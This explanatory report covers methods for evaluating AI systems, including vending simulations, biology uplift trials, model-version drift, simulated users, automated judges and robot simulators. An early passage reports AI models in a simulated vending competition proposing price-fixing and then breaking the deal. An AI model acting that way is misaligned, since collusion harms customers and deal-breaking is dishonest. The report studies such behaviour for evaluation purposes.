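Andon Labs also runs a simulated vending business, and Anthropic's shop began as a test of whether the simulation's results carried over to the physical world. In the current version of the simulation, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI agent manages stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year. The agent's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Five runs in a real shop would take five years, or one year with five shops that had similar customers.

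Each run of a simulation starts afresh, so evaluators can study how AI systems affect each other without a lasting effect on anyone's prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which three AI models ran competing vending machines. One proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. With real machines, this would have been an attempt to fix prices at real customers' expense.

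A simulation contains only the surprises its designers thought of. In the real shop, an employee proposed agreeing in advance on a price for a large delivery of onions. The AI manager was enthusiastic until somebody pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Another employee persuaded the shopkeeper that a colleague had been elected the company's chief executive. Andon Labs has used experience from the shop to improve the simulation, which now includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds. A real shop is useful for discovering new kinds of mistakes, and researchers can then use a simulation to measure how often each model makes them.

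Researchers can sometimes run several copies of a real market at once. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents traded employees' belongings with each other. Anthropic ran four versions in parallel but exchanged goods according to only one. This worked because the agents did not consult their owners during trading, so an owner's reaction in one version could not affect another.

It is much harder to run copies of a trial once an AI system manages people. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs has moved on to AI-run shops and cafés. In San Francisco, an AI agent hired two full-time shop workers. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI system's judgement alone. At an assumed $25 an hour, the two jobs cost about $104,000 a year, and Andon Labs can't restart the year if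 the agent runs the shop badly. Its co-founder, Lukas Petersson, says of the vending machine that he doesn't think "humans can do much better", but he cites no shop run by people under the same conditions.

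## Finishing before the AI system has changed

A study with people takes months, and developers release new AI systems in the meantime. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a note from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, covers 741 AI-related projects in the largest trial registry in economics. Their planned length averages 11.3 months, enough time for more than three generations of leading models. Some trials take two years or longer, and the model tested may no longer be available when the results come out.

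### A trial's calendar

The sessions in Active Site's trial took 58 days and ended on August 22, 2025. Hong and colleagues dated their paper February 18, 2026, 180 days after the last session. By then they could cite safety documents for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two models that no participant had used.

The following calendar is invented, for a trial with eight weeks of sessions.

| Stage | Length | Weeks, one stage at a time | Weeks, with overlap |
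|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 8 weeks | 1–8 | 1–8 |
| Ethics and safety review | 6 weeks | 9–14 | 7–12 |
| Pilot | 6 weeks | 15–20 | 13–18 |
| Recruitment and training | 6 weeks | 21–26 | 13–18 |
| Sessions | 8 weeks | 27–34 | 19–26 |
| Scoring | 3 weeks | 35–37 | During sessions, ending in week 27 |
| Analysis | 5 weeks | 38–42 | Code during sessions, results in weeks 28–29 |
| Writing and publication | 10 weeks | 43–52 | Methods during sessions, the rest in weeks 30–35 |

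Overlapping the stages cuts the total from 52 weeks to 35. Active Site overlapped some of them by registering its detailed analysis plan after the sessions had started and writing the analysis code before learning which results belonged to which arm. An outside company sequenced participants' DNA samples within 24 hours, so that part of the checking didn't have to wait for the end.

Some stages have to wait for others. A pilot with human volunteers can't start without ethics approval, and analysis can't start without results. Running stages at the same time is also risky. If the team recruits during the pilot and the pilot shows that the task is too hard, 150 people may already have kept their summer free for the study. A team that relies on students and can't start in June might have to wait a year.

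### What fits before a release

AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned release, according to METR. Most of the early stages don't need the new model, so a well-prepared team could start the sessions on the day training ends. In the calendar above, the sessions, scoring and main analysis would still take 11 weeks.

Waiting that long would mean skipping several releases. Righetti counted four launches of leading models during Active Site's eight weeks of sessions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, Sonnet 5 on June 30, Opus 5 on July 24 and Fable 5.1 on September 1, an average of one every four weeks.

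Developers run only short human trials before release, and they report them in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and safety tests. The table lists exercises from three of Anthropic's 2026 system cards, for Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Each exercise gave participants up to 16 hours. (Mythos 5 and 5.1 are the same models as Fable 5 and 5.1, with fewer safeguards.)

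| Model | Task | People with AI | People without AI | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Write a protocol for making a virus | 12, plus 10 with the older Opus 4.6 | 6 | Earlier |
| Mythos Preview, April | Plan a catastrophic biological attack | 10 | None | Earlier |
| Mythos 5, June | Plan a crop's defence against an engineered disease | 6 biologists, each with an AI expert | None | Final |
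| Mythos 5.1, September | Plan a crop's defence against an engineered disease | 5 biologists, each with an AI expert | None | Mostly earlier |

Active Site scheduled 156 hours per participant, nearly ten times as many as Anthropic did. Anthropic's participants also worked only on paper, so its exercises didn't test whether anyone could carry out a plan. Anthropic is supporting longer studies of laboratory skills to test this, separately from its releases.

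Even a 16-hour trial took too long to run on the finished model. Anthropic ran its human trials of Mythos Preview on an earlier version because they take more time than automated tests. It then compared the two versions on automated tests and found their relevant abilities similar. For the Mythos 5 trials that used an earlier version, Anthropic made no direct comparison but expected the abilities to be broadly similar. They may well be, but if the last weeks of training added a useful skill, those trials would not have measured it.

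Shortening a trial can also change its result. People who used Claude Opus 4.5 for the virus protocol had four days to complete their 16 hours of work and made 5.6 critical errors on average. People who used the newer Opus 4.6 had three days and made 6.6. The newer model may have been less helpful, or its users may have done worse because they had one day less. With about ten people per group, chance could also explain the difference.

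According to the September card, Anthropic may now skip human trials for models that don't advance the frontier, which saves effort for trials of the strongest models. Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 both describe models less capable than the company's best. However, the company has to judge whether a model advances the frontier mainly from automated tests, and human trials are partly a check on those tests.

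Outside testers work under the same time pressure. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio tested an OpenAI model with benchmarks, multi-step computer tasks and assessments by its own scientists. A large human trial is possible before release if each person's part is short, as in Amazon's two-day study of attack planning.

### When the model changes during the study

Hong and colleagues gave everyone in the AI arm access to GPT-5 on day 28 of Active Site's 39 session days, and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The comparison between the arms was still fair, but the trial measured the effect of eight weeks' access to a changing set of models.

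The change also affected some tasks more than others. Participants could start the RNA task only on day 23, so they had GPT-5 for up to 12 of the task's 17 days, compared with 12 of the 39 days in the whole trial. If AI had helped more with RNA than with growing cells, the newer model could have been the reason.

Suppose 20% of people succeed at a task without AI, 30% with an old model and 50% with a new one. If a trial switches its whole AI arm from the old model to the new one halfway through, and half the results come from each period, the AI arm's success rate will be 40%, which is 20 percentage points higher than without AI. That estimate is correct for this mixture of models, but it overstates the old model's benefit of 10 points and understates the new model's benefit of 30.

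Paskov and colleagues consider it worse when participants have different versions at the same time, since they are no longer receiving the same treatment. Suppose a provider updates the accounts of its heaviest users first, and these users are also the most skilled participants. With either version, 40% of them would succeed, compared with 20% of the others. The new version will appear to double the success rate even though it adds nothing, because participants were randomly assigned to get AI but not to get a particular version.

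The control arm can change too. CGD points out that people adopt AI on their own during a trial. If search engines add better AI answers halfway through and the control arm's success rate rises from 20% to 30%, the measured benefit shrinks even though the AI system under test is as good as before.

A model can become unavailable during a trial. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic suspended access to both models three days after their launch. By July 24, Anthropic was again describing Fable 5 as its most capable generally available model. Researchers who started a trial of either model on launch day would have lost access to it in the first week, without knowing whether it would return.

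### Frozen versions and version records

The simplest protection is to test a frozen version of the system, which the provider promises not to change until the study ends. Paskov and colleagues suggest that providers also give researchers secure access to old versions, without releasing them to the public. If a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, researchers can keep their own copy and don't need that promise.

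A promise to keep an AI system unchanged during an experiment has to cover the whole product. Hidden instructions, safety filters and tools also affect the system's answers, and a company can change any of them without changing the model. For example, Anthropic revised some of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its launch.

The longer a trial runs, the more outdated a frozen model becomes, and participants may know that a better one is out and use it secretly. Freezing is still the right choice for studying what one model can do. To study what happens when people have whatever AI is current, the evaluator should allow updates, give each one to the whole AI arm on the same day, and record the date.

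Evaluators need to log which model gave each answer, along with the date, the tools and the safety settings, because the model can change during a trial. When a safety filter in the Fable 5 app flags a request, the app passes it to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal by default instead. A biology trial that used the app and recorded the model's name only at the start could attribute many of Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

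Some updates come without notice, but an evaluator can check for them by asking the system the same 50 questions before every session. At an assumed five cents per answer, that costs about $100 for 39 sessions. If the refusal rate rose from 5% to 30%, the number of refusals would jump from two or three to about 15, and the evaluator would notice the same day. Reliably detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take more than 400 questions before the change and as many after it. Evaluators have little reason to skip the 50-question check, since it is inexpensive and can catch large changes.

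### Skill now and skill after years of practice

A trial measures how well people use AI for a task today, but someone deciding whether to release a model may want to know how well people would use it after several more years of practice. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people confuse these two questions.

Active Site's participants probably left some of the models' abilities unused. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault. But participants who used AI more weren't clearly better at growing cells. This is weak evidence about the effect of practice, because struggling participants may have asked for more help, and eight weeks of use may not show what several years would.

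To estimate the benefit for skilled users, an evaluator can add a third arm in which each participant works with an AI expert. If 20% succeed without AI, 30% with AI, and 45% with AI and an expert, the benefit today is 10 percentage points, and 25 points is a rough estimate of what it could be after users have practised. That estimate may be too high if most people never become that skilled or if the expert also helps in other ways, and too low if other companies build better tools around the model, which METR notes could take months.

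Anthropic's crop-disease exercises paired biologists with AI experts but had no comparison group without the experts, so they can't show how much the pairing added. In the virus-protocol trial, Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols on its own. These averaged 4.0 critical errors, compared with 4.3 for people using the model. The people apparently didn't limit the model's performance much on this task, though this is weak evidence about work at a laboratory bench.

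How much future practice matters depends on how long people can use the model. If a company replaces a model after six months, few people will get years of practice with it, and their skills will carry over to its successors. If the weights are public, someone could still be using the model in ten years.

### How quickly findings age

A result showing that AI helps usually stays useful for longer than one showing that it doesn't. If a 2025 model helped novices, a stronger model in 2026 probably will too, unless its developer has added safeguards that block the help. If the 2025 model didn't help, the 2026 model still might, because it may not make the same mistakes.

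A finding can become outdated even if the model stays the same. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra system card covering dots, which are always-on agents that run on that model. A trial in which people asked GPT-6 Astra questions in a chat window wouldn't reveal much about an agent that keeps working after the user leaves.

CGD proposes a registry where researchers would post results before writing the paper. This could have given Active Site's readers the results several months earlier, although studies of dangerous abilities need a security review before anything becomes public. CGD also wants trials whose lessons still apply to later models, but says how to design them is an open question. One suggestion is to add an arm with a cheaper model, or one that runs on most phones. This could show whether the benefit depends on using the best model, though the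 extra arm would need its own participants.

### Two trials a year

Righetti accepts that a long trial for every release is infeasible. He wants about two in-depth trials a year, and more later on. As METR describes his proposal, companies would still run benchmarks for each release, and the trials would show whether the benchmarks were still a good guide.

Even if a new trial started every 26 weeks, results would still be fairly old when people used them. Active Site's paper appeared 34 weeks after the first session of its trial. If every trial took that long to report, the latest available result would be between 34 and 60 weeks old, counting from its first session.

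| Schedule | Results after | Age of the latest result | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials a year, Active Site's speed | 34 weeks | 34–60 weeks | 47 weeks |
| Four trials a year, Active Site's speed | 34 weeks | 34–47 weeks | About 40 weeks |
| Two trials a year, faster reporting | 11 weeks | 11–37 weeks | 24 weeks |

Doubling the number of trials makes the evidence about six weeks newer on average. Reporting the main result after 11 weeks, as in the invented calendar, makes it 23 weeks newer and requires no extra participants. A funder who wants fresher evidence should therefore pay for faster scoring and analysis before paying for more trials. Even then, the evidence would be 24 weeks old on average. A company releasing models at Anthropic's pace between June and September would release about six in that time, though only two of the four models Anthropic released in those months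 advanced its frontier.

Righetti's proposal depends on companies being able to reverse their release decisions. If a company runs a model on its own computers and a later trial finds a danger, the company can add safeguards or withdraw the model. He thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He excludes releases that nobody can take back and cases where the stakes are too high or the gaps between trials are too long.

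Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 shows that a company can withdraw a model within days, although people keep what they have already learned from it and a thief who has copied the weights can keep using them. Adding safeguards may take much longer. Righetti estimates that recent filters for dangerous biology and chemistry requests took months to develop, and he wants companies to build such safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Otherwise a company could reverse its decision to release a model only by taking the product away from all its customers, which it would be reluctant to do.

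A company can also apply safeguards first and use trials to decide whether to relax them. Anthropic does something like the first step, treating its recent models as if they could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, though it isn't sure they could. A late trial result is then less dangerous, because any mistake in the meantime is more likely to be too much caution than too little. However, the filters sometimes block harmless questions from legitimate biologists.

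For models that companies run themselves, with safeguards ready, two trials a year would be a large improvement on a few days of planning exercises. But benchmarks and a six-month-old trial of a weaker model would not justify publishing a model's weights. Before publishing them, the developer should wait for a trial of the model itself, even if it takes 11 weeks and competitors release several models in the meantime.

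## Replacing part of the experiment with something cheaper

AI companies can't run a long trial of every model, so they rely mostly on substitutes such as benchmarks, simulators and surveys. A substitute is useful if its results predict what the full experiment would have found. Somebody has to check that they do, because a substitute can give the same wrong answer every time.

### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

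Biology offers an unusually direct comparison, since researchers tested AI models from mid-2025 in three ways:

| Test | Who did the work | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting benchmark | OpenAI's o3, alone | – | Outscored 94% of experts |
| Eight sets of biology tasks on a screen | Novices | About 5% correct | Over 17% correct |
| Core sequence in Active Site's laboratory | Novices | 6.6% finished | 5.2% finished |

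The middle row comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Ten people without a science background answered questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each and were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. AI access multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the virology benchmark, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts using the internet.

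A study like this needs no laboratory or safety officers and takes much less of the participants' time. The longest task took up to 13 hours, a twelfth of the 156 hours that Active Site scheduled for each person. But the result would have suggested a much larger benefit than the laboratory trial found, and there are several possible reasons for the difference.

One possible explanation is low statistical power, though it can't account for the whole gap. Active Site's trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it would probably have detected one as large as the benefit on screen. Multiplying the control arm's odds of completion by 4.16 would have raised its completion rate from 6.6% to about 23%. By the earlier sample-size formula, a trial of that size had nearly a 90% chance of detecting such a difference, or somewhat less with the stricter test the team used.

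Laboratory work also takes hands-on skill. A novice can read how to keep cells free of bacteria and still contaminate them. In Hong and colleagues' study, participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports a similar pattern among working researchers, who use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. However, AI seemed to help most with growing cells in Hong and colleagues' study, even though that task depends a good deal on technique.

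Novices may also be poor at elicitation, which means getting an AI system to show what it can do. On a molecular biology benchmark, the best AI model in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 49.2% by itself, while novices who could consult several models scored 25.3%. But these novices did far better on the screen-based tasks than people without AI, so poor elicitation explains the gap only if novices were much worse at it in the laboratory. They may have been, because a beginner has to notice what is wrong with a dish of cells before asking about it, whereas a benchmark question describes the problem in an expert's words.

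Mistakes by the AI systems are a better-documented cause. Active Site chose its models partly for their scores on questions about assembling DNA, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave novices bad advice on that task.

The kind of question also seems to matter. Of the eight task sets, the closest in subject to the laboratory trial was a virology design problem. People scored 58.2% on it without AI and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, so AI could not help by finding it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result less reliable. Still, it suggests that much of AI's benefit on screen came from finding facts, and that some of the gap would remain even if novices had perfect laboratory technique.

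Screen-based studies don't always find that AI helps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant benefit, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. Those studies used older models, and the later study found a larger benefit. Screen-based results can therefore go out of date as quickly as laboratory results, but they cost much less to replace.

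Benchmarks and screen-based studies are most trustworthy for the parts of a job that people do on a screen. If a model can't choose the right DNA fragments in a software test, a novice relying on it will probably choose the wrong ones too. A high score shows only that this one obstacle is gone. New benchmarks try to cover more of them. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks built on raw experimental data, including failed experiments and ambiguous images, instead of the clean charts that scientists select for papers. That should make the test more realistic, but whether its scores predict novices' success will be unknown until someone compares them with the results of a trial.

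### Simulated users

Some benchmarks use a language model in place of a human customer. In τ-bench, a widely used test, the model asks for things such as a flight change or a return, and the AI agent being tested handles the request. The simulated customer is always available, doesn't get tired, and can hold hundreds of conversations at once.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) replaced the simulated customers with 451 people and kept the agent and all 165 tasks the same. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

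The simulated customers were easier for the agent to deal with than people were. They supplied names and order numbers before the agent asked, and they seldom lost patience. About 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of those from GPT-4o, one of the 31 simulators. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. A prompt describing how people behave made some of one simulator's habits more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

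An evaluator who only wants to rank agents could use a simulator that inflates all their scores equally. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether the inflation is equal. They used one agent for the main study and a second mainly to check that the ranking of the simulators held, so an easy simulated customer might help weak agents more than strong ones.

In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), changing only the simulator moved an agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The team then gave 18 of the shopping tasks to people in four countries. These tasks were spread evenly across six difficulty levels, so the agent's average success rate with the simulator was 50%. With people in the United States, the average was 45.2%, but at a typical difficulty level the two rates differed by 15 percentage points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had never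 completed with the simulator, and with 39.0% on tasks it had completed 60% of the time.

Part of the error on the hardest tasks would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the team ran each task only five times to measure its difficulty. A task with no successes in five runs may still have a true success rate of 10% or 20%. The small number of runs doesn't explain why the agent did so much worse than expected on the moderate tasks.

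The simulator's typical error was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points). The agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and an evaluator who tested only with simulated users would have missed that difference.

Simulation saves only a modest amount of money on a single test of an agent. Each task takes a person about ten minutes, so at an assumed $15 an hour, paying three people to do each of the 165 tasks would cost about $1,240, plus the recruitment company's fee. The saving becomes large for a developer who tests a hundred versions of an agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators and then checking a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people, which seems right for customer service. A simulator is much less suitable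 for a study of novices in biology, because a language model told to act like a beginner still has the knowledge that a beginner lacks, and it can't make physical mistakes such as spilling a sample.

### Automated judges

An automated judge replaces only the people who score the work. An ordinary language model can do the scoring with a suitable prompt, but it may be too generous. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate customer-service conversations that the human participants had also rated. Its overall ratings were higher than theirs by 18% of the scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

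Scores from a fixed rule can differ even more from people's judgments. τ-bench counts a conversation as a success if the shop's or airline's database ends up in exactly the right state. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successes, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. The people weren't necessarily right, because a customer can't see the database and may believe an agent that wrongly says it has issued a refund. Before choosing a judge, an evaluator has to decide whether the goal is a correct database or a satisfied customer.

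A judge trained on human decisions can do better. Arena runs a public ranking of AI models, in which people see two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. A new model needs days to collect enough votes. In July 2026, Arena introduced a system that predicts the votes instead and produces a ranking in under an hour. (Arena calls it AutoEval, but it has no connection with the robot system of that name.)

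The system uses a reward model, an AI model that gives each answer a score for how much people would like it. Arena trained it on millions of past votes. To rank a new model, Arena takes real requests that people have already sent, has the new model answer them, and scores its answers against those of an older model. The difference between the two scores becomes a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

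Equal predicted scores give each side a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a one-point lead gives the leader a 73% chance. Arena counts these probabilities as fractions of a vote and calculates the ranking in the usual way. Once enough people have voted, it updates the predicted scores.

To check the system, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rank models released later. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation above 0.98. This is a good test, because the reward model was not trained on any votes for the models it ranked. But a high rank correlation is easier to reach when the list includes models with very different scores. In direct comparisons, the system picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when they differed by more than 10 points on Arena's scale. Models within 5 points of each other are too close to separate even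 with human votes.

Arena recommends using the predictions to choose which models to put through a full round of voting. They are less suitable for a final decision between two close models, and they measure what people like, not whether an answer is correct or helps anyone finish a task. The reward model also needs regular retraining, because people's preferences change and the differences between good models become harder to see. Few evaluators have millions of human decisions to train on. Amazon's study of attack planning produced 709 plans, far too few to train a reward model from scratch.

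### Robot simulators

A physics simulator calculates how a robot and the objects around it move from their shapes, weights and friction. A learned simulator is an AI model that predicts the next camera image from the robot's last movement. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) describes how a learned simulator can replace a real trial. The robot's control program receives a predicted image and chooses a movement, the simulator predicts the next image, and this repeats until the task ends. An evaluator can start every trial from a chosen position and reset it instantly, and nothing breaks when the robot makes a mistake.

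Simulators are weakest where robots most often fail, such as when a gripper touches a slippery object. Learned simulators can also produce images of things that wouldn't happen. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that one learned simulator correctly predicted whether robots followed instructions but underestimated how well they carried them out. Researchers checked another against more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a robot-control system. At five minutes each, those trials would take about 133 hours, so checking a simulator is mainly worthwhile for a team that will use it many times.

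A simulator can get the average failure rate right while getting many individual trials wrong. Suppose a robot really fails in 10% of trials, and the simulator counts half of those failures as successes and 5% of the successes as failures. It will report a failure rate of 9.5%, which is almost right, but nearly half of the failures it reports would not happen in reality. An engineer who used those cases to improve the robot would waste a lot of time. An evaluator has to run the same cases in the simulator and on the robot and compare them one by one to find this problem.

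### Choosing the most informative robot trials

An evaluator can also keep the real robot and run fewer trials. If a robot has picked up a block from three neighbouring spots on a table, a fourth attempt between them will probably succeed too, so the evaluator would learn more from a trial in an untested corner.

*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) automates this choice with a method it calls active testing. After 30 randomly chosen trials, a statistical model predicts how well the robot would do in every other arrangement and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The software picks the arrangement that should reduce the uncertainty most, an operator runs that trial, and the model updates its predictions before the software picks again.

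To find out how many trials this saves, the team first tested nearly every condition, running 2,331 real trials on three tasks, such as setting a cup upright, with up to 121 object positions, three table heights and three camera positions. They then replayed the recorded results with a limit of 100 trials per task. Active testing typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials than random testing to predict the robot's scores equally accurately.

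At about a minute per trial, that saves 20 to 40 minutes per task, so the method is more valuable when each trial is slow or expensive. The replay also didn't include the work of changing the scene. If the software selects a new table height and camera position after every trial, making those changes could use up much of the time saved. An operator could spend less time on changes by limiting the software to one table height per batch of trials.

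The chosen trials aren't a random sample, so their average can be misleading. If the software keeps picking difficult corners of the table, a good robot will have a low success rate in those trials. The evaluator has to report the statistical model's estimate for all the arrangements instead.

### Phased launches and natural experiments

Companies often introduce a product in stages, and evaluators can use the people who don't have it yet as a control group. Nobody has to recruit or pay participants, and the participants do their normal work with their normal tools. Paskov and colleagues list phased launches and natural experiments among the solutions practitioners proposed. In a natural experiment, an outside event, such as a service failure, determines who has access to AI.

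If the company chooses at random which offices get the product first, the launch is a randomized controlled trial, with the same loss of precision as assigning whole school classes. If it starts with the most eager offices, the evaluator can compare how much each group's output changed instead of comparing the output itself. In an invented example, the first offices go from 20 completed requests an hour to 26, and the offices still waiting go from 18 to 21. The estimated effect of AI is (26 − 20) − (21 − 18) = 3 requests an hour, half of the first offices' improvement.

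This calculation assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the product. The evaluator can partly check this by looking at the months before the launch. If the keen offices were already improving faster, the estimate of 3 is too high.

Customers' work before and after Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 could have served as a natural experiment, but only for measuring the model's advantage over the next best model, not over working without AI, because most customers could switch to another model. Natural experiments that rely on a launch also can't help decide whether a dangerous ability is safe to release, because people already have the ability by the time the experiment begins.

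### Surveys and usage logs

Surveys and logs are cheaper still, but they provide little evidence of what would have happened without AI. Developers in METR's first study thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. In Active Site's study, participants without AI became more confident between the second week and the eighth that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less confident that it was helping.

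People can also be wrong about how AI helps. Zhang and colleagues asked their participants which kind of help was most useful, and only 12% chose finding errors. Yet correcting major errors was one of the clearest differences between answers written with and without AI. (An AI model identified the corrections, so this measure is uncertain too.)

Logs at least record what people did. For example, METR mentions that Claude Code wrote about 4% of the changes recorded on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. That figure measures how widely people use the tool, but it doesn't show whether they would have written the same code in the same time without it, or whether anyone needed the code. Surveys and logs are useful for finding out who uses an AI system and where they get stuck, which can help an evaluator choose the task for a proper trial.

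### Combining cheap scores with a few real outcomes

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between many cheap results and a few expensive ones. Let f be the cheap score for a case, such as a simulated robot trial, and y the real outcome for the same case. The evaluator collects f for N cases and both f and y for n cases chosen at random, and calculates:

estimate = mean of f over the N cases + mean of (y − f) over the n cases

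Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trials. An operator then runs the real robot in 50 randomly chosen scenes, and it succeeds in 62% of them, compared with 78% for the same scenes in simulation. The simulator overestimated success by 16 percentage points in those scenes, and subtracting this from 80% gives an estimated real-world success rate of 64%.

On average this gives the right answer however bad the simulator is, as *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) points out in applying the method to robots. A bad simulator makes the estimate less precise, because the correction then varies a lot from case to case. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, is about:

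Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

The first term almost disappears when N is large, since simulated trials cost little. The second depends on how closely f follows y. An evaluator can reduce it by multiplying f by a constant, λ, wherever it appears in the estimate. The best λ is the covariance of y and f divided by Var(f), which leaves:

Var(y − λf) = (1 − ρ²) × Var(y)

Here ρ is the correlation between f and y. If ρ is 0.8, the evaluator needs 1 − 0.8² = 36% as many real outcomes as before. The table applies this to the 290 trials per robot needed to tell a 70% success rate from an 80% one.

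| Correlation between f and y | Share of real trials still needed | Real trials per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 55 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 104 |
| 0.72 | 48% | 140 |
| 0.59 | 65% | 189 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 264 |

How much f helps depends on how it is scaled. If f and y have equal variance and the evaluator doesn't rescale f, the variance of y − f is 2(1 − ρ) times that of y. A correlation of 0.5 then doesn't reduce the variance at all, and a lower one makes the estimate less precise than the real trials alone.

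*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested the method with a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For one control program, the simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the method saved over 25% of the real trials. For another, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved over 20%. The table would predict savings of 52% and 35% at these correlations. The team didn't scale f, and it used confidence intervals that are guaranteed to hold even for small samples, which makes them wider. The team's figures are probably a better guide than the table's to what a careful evaluator would save today.

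The second program also showed that a correlation can depend on a single test condition. The team had placed the objects in four starting positions, one much harder than the rest. When they left out the hard position, the correlation fell from 0.59 to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator had correctly predicted which position was hard, but it couldn't predict which objects the robot would drop in the other three.

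The same formula can reduce the work of expert judges. Suppose an AI model scores all 709 of Amazon's plans, experts score a random 200, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8. The result is about as precise as if experts had scored 370 plans. Scoring 170 fewer plans saves at least 680 expert ratings, or $68,000 if each rating takes an hour and experts are paid $100 an hour. The evaluator should calculate the correction separately for plans written with and without AI. Otherwise, if the AI model gives higher scores to a chatbot's style, it would overrate the plans written with AI, and a single correction for all plans would hide the error.

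Predicting how well each participant will do can also make a trial more precise without replacing any real outcomes, just as adjusting for pupils' earlier scores does. Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, tested this with language models in three case studies. Most of the gain came from turning text into numbers that a statistical model could use, though the language models' general knowledge sometimes helped too. As long as the predictions use only information from before the random assignment, a poor one adds little precision but can't bias the result towards either arm.

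### When the correction stops working

The correction is valid only for the kind of case it came from, and a new AI model is often a new kind of case. Suppose an old model scores 60% on a benchmark and succeeds in 30% of real tasks, so the correction is −30 points. A new model scores 80%, and the evaluator applies the old correction to predict 50%. If the developer trained the new model on tasks that resemble the benchmark, its real success rate could be 35%. The rate could also be 70%, if the new model no longer makes a mistake that caused the old one to fail tasks it had otherwise done well. More benchmark scores wouldn't reveal either error, so the evaluator needs some real outcomes with the new model.

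This is a practical problem in biology. The old gap between benchmark and laboratory performance may overstate the gap for 2026 models, because newer models avoid several of the mistakes that held participants back in 2025. Nobody has measured the new gap.

The formula also needs many pairs of f and y. A robot simulator gives a separate score for every scene, so 50 real trials provide 50 pairs. A biology benchmark gives one score for each AI model, and each laboratory trial adds at most a few pairs. Even at two trials a year, learning how closely benchmark scores follow laboratory results would take many years. For now, the method can save a lot of work in robotics and in scoring, but very little in trials like Active Site's.

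Choosing real cases for convenience causes a similar error. If an operator tests only light plastic objects because glass might break, the correction will be too optimistic for glass. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a robot causes a fire once in 1,000 trials and the simulator doesn't include fire, 50 real trials have only about a 5% chance of producing one.

### Deciding when to pay for the full experiment

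An evaluator can work through the decision in this order:

1. Write down the decision and the result that would change it. If the company will add the same safeguards whatever the trial finds, the trial can't improve that decision.
2. Run the benchmarks and screen-based tests first. Stop if they settle the question, for example because the model fails a step that its users couldn't do without it.
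3. List what the cheap tests leave out, such as manual skill or impatient customers, and find out whether anyone has compared them with real outcomes for similar AI systems.
4. If a cheap score exists for each case, collect 30 to 50 real outcomes at random and measure the correlation. If it is high, combine the two kinds of result. If it is close to zero, spend the money on real trials.
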